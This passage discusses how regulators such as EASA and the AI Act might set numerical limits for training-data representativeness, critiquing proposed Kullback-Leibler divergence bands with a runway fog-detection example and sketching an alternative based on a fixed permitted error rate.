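EASA asks for a "necessary level" of representativeness, and the AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently" representative, but neither gives a number. Stefani and colleagues see this as a gap and propose bands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the planned and actual distribution of a parameter. The match is excellent below 0.05, good from 0.05 to 0.15, and fails at 0.5 or above. They present the bands as engineering advice, not regulatory limits.

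Fixed numerical limits would apply equally to all applicants and make it harder to choose a limit after seeing the result. They would also help developers like those Heyn and colleagues interviewed, who had no criteria for deciding when their data were complete. Without them, the verdict can depend on the limit chosen. Researchers on the ForMuLA project by EASA and Collins Aerospace used a statistical test to judge data on flight durations, and reported that a different significance level could change the verdict.

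The proposed bands work well in the fog example. If 5% of the test images show fog and 40% of the operational ones do, the divergence is

$$0.60 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.95} + 0.40 \ln\frac{0.40}{0.05} \approx 0.56$$

so the data fail. But suppose instead that dense fog makes up 0.5% of operation and is missing from the test data. With the share of one in a million that Stefani and colleagues assign to empty bins, the divergence is about 0.04, which counts as excellent. If the detector always fails in dense fog, that condition alone causes one error in every 200 images. Their separate completeness check would find the gap, provided that dense fog has its own bin. The threshold for representativeness would not.

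The argument for letting applicants set the numbers is that the same difference can be harmless for one component and dangerous for another. The Brussels research centre CERRE says in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) that general criteria are inherently difficult to derive because high-risk systems and their uses vary so much. It suggests a general principle for setting the level of accuracy, with more detailed guidance for particular areas of risk. EASA likewise has the applicant define acceptable levels for a model's metrics, and cites the MLEAP project's finding that experts must judge completeness case by case.

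The weakness of this approach is that the applicant benefits from a lenient limit. EASA partly addresses this by advising applicants to set the requirements for a statistical method before choosing one, so that they don't justify the choice afterwards. TÜV AUSTRIA's certification scheme similarly has developers state a minimum performance and then test against it.

A regulator could also fix the permitted error rate and have the applicant work out what that means for the data. Suppose the limit for the runway detector is 3%, and tests show error rates of 1% in clear weather and 20% in fog. The detector stays within the limit as long as the share of fog, $q$, satisfies

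$$1\% + 19\% \times q \le 3\%$$

so $q$ can be at most about 10.5%. The applicant would submit this figure with the test results, ideally lowered to allow for uncertainty in the two error rates. The airline could then check it by counting foggy landings, without needing the correct answer for a single image. It would still need labelled images from time to time, because denser fog could raise the 20% without changing the count.
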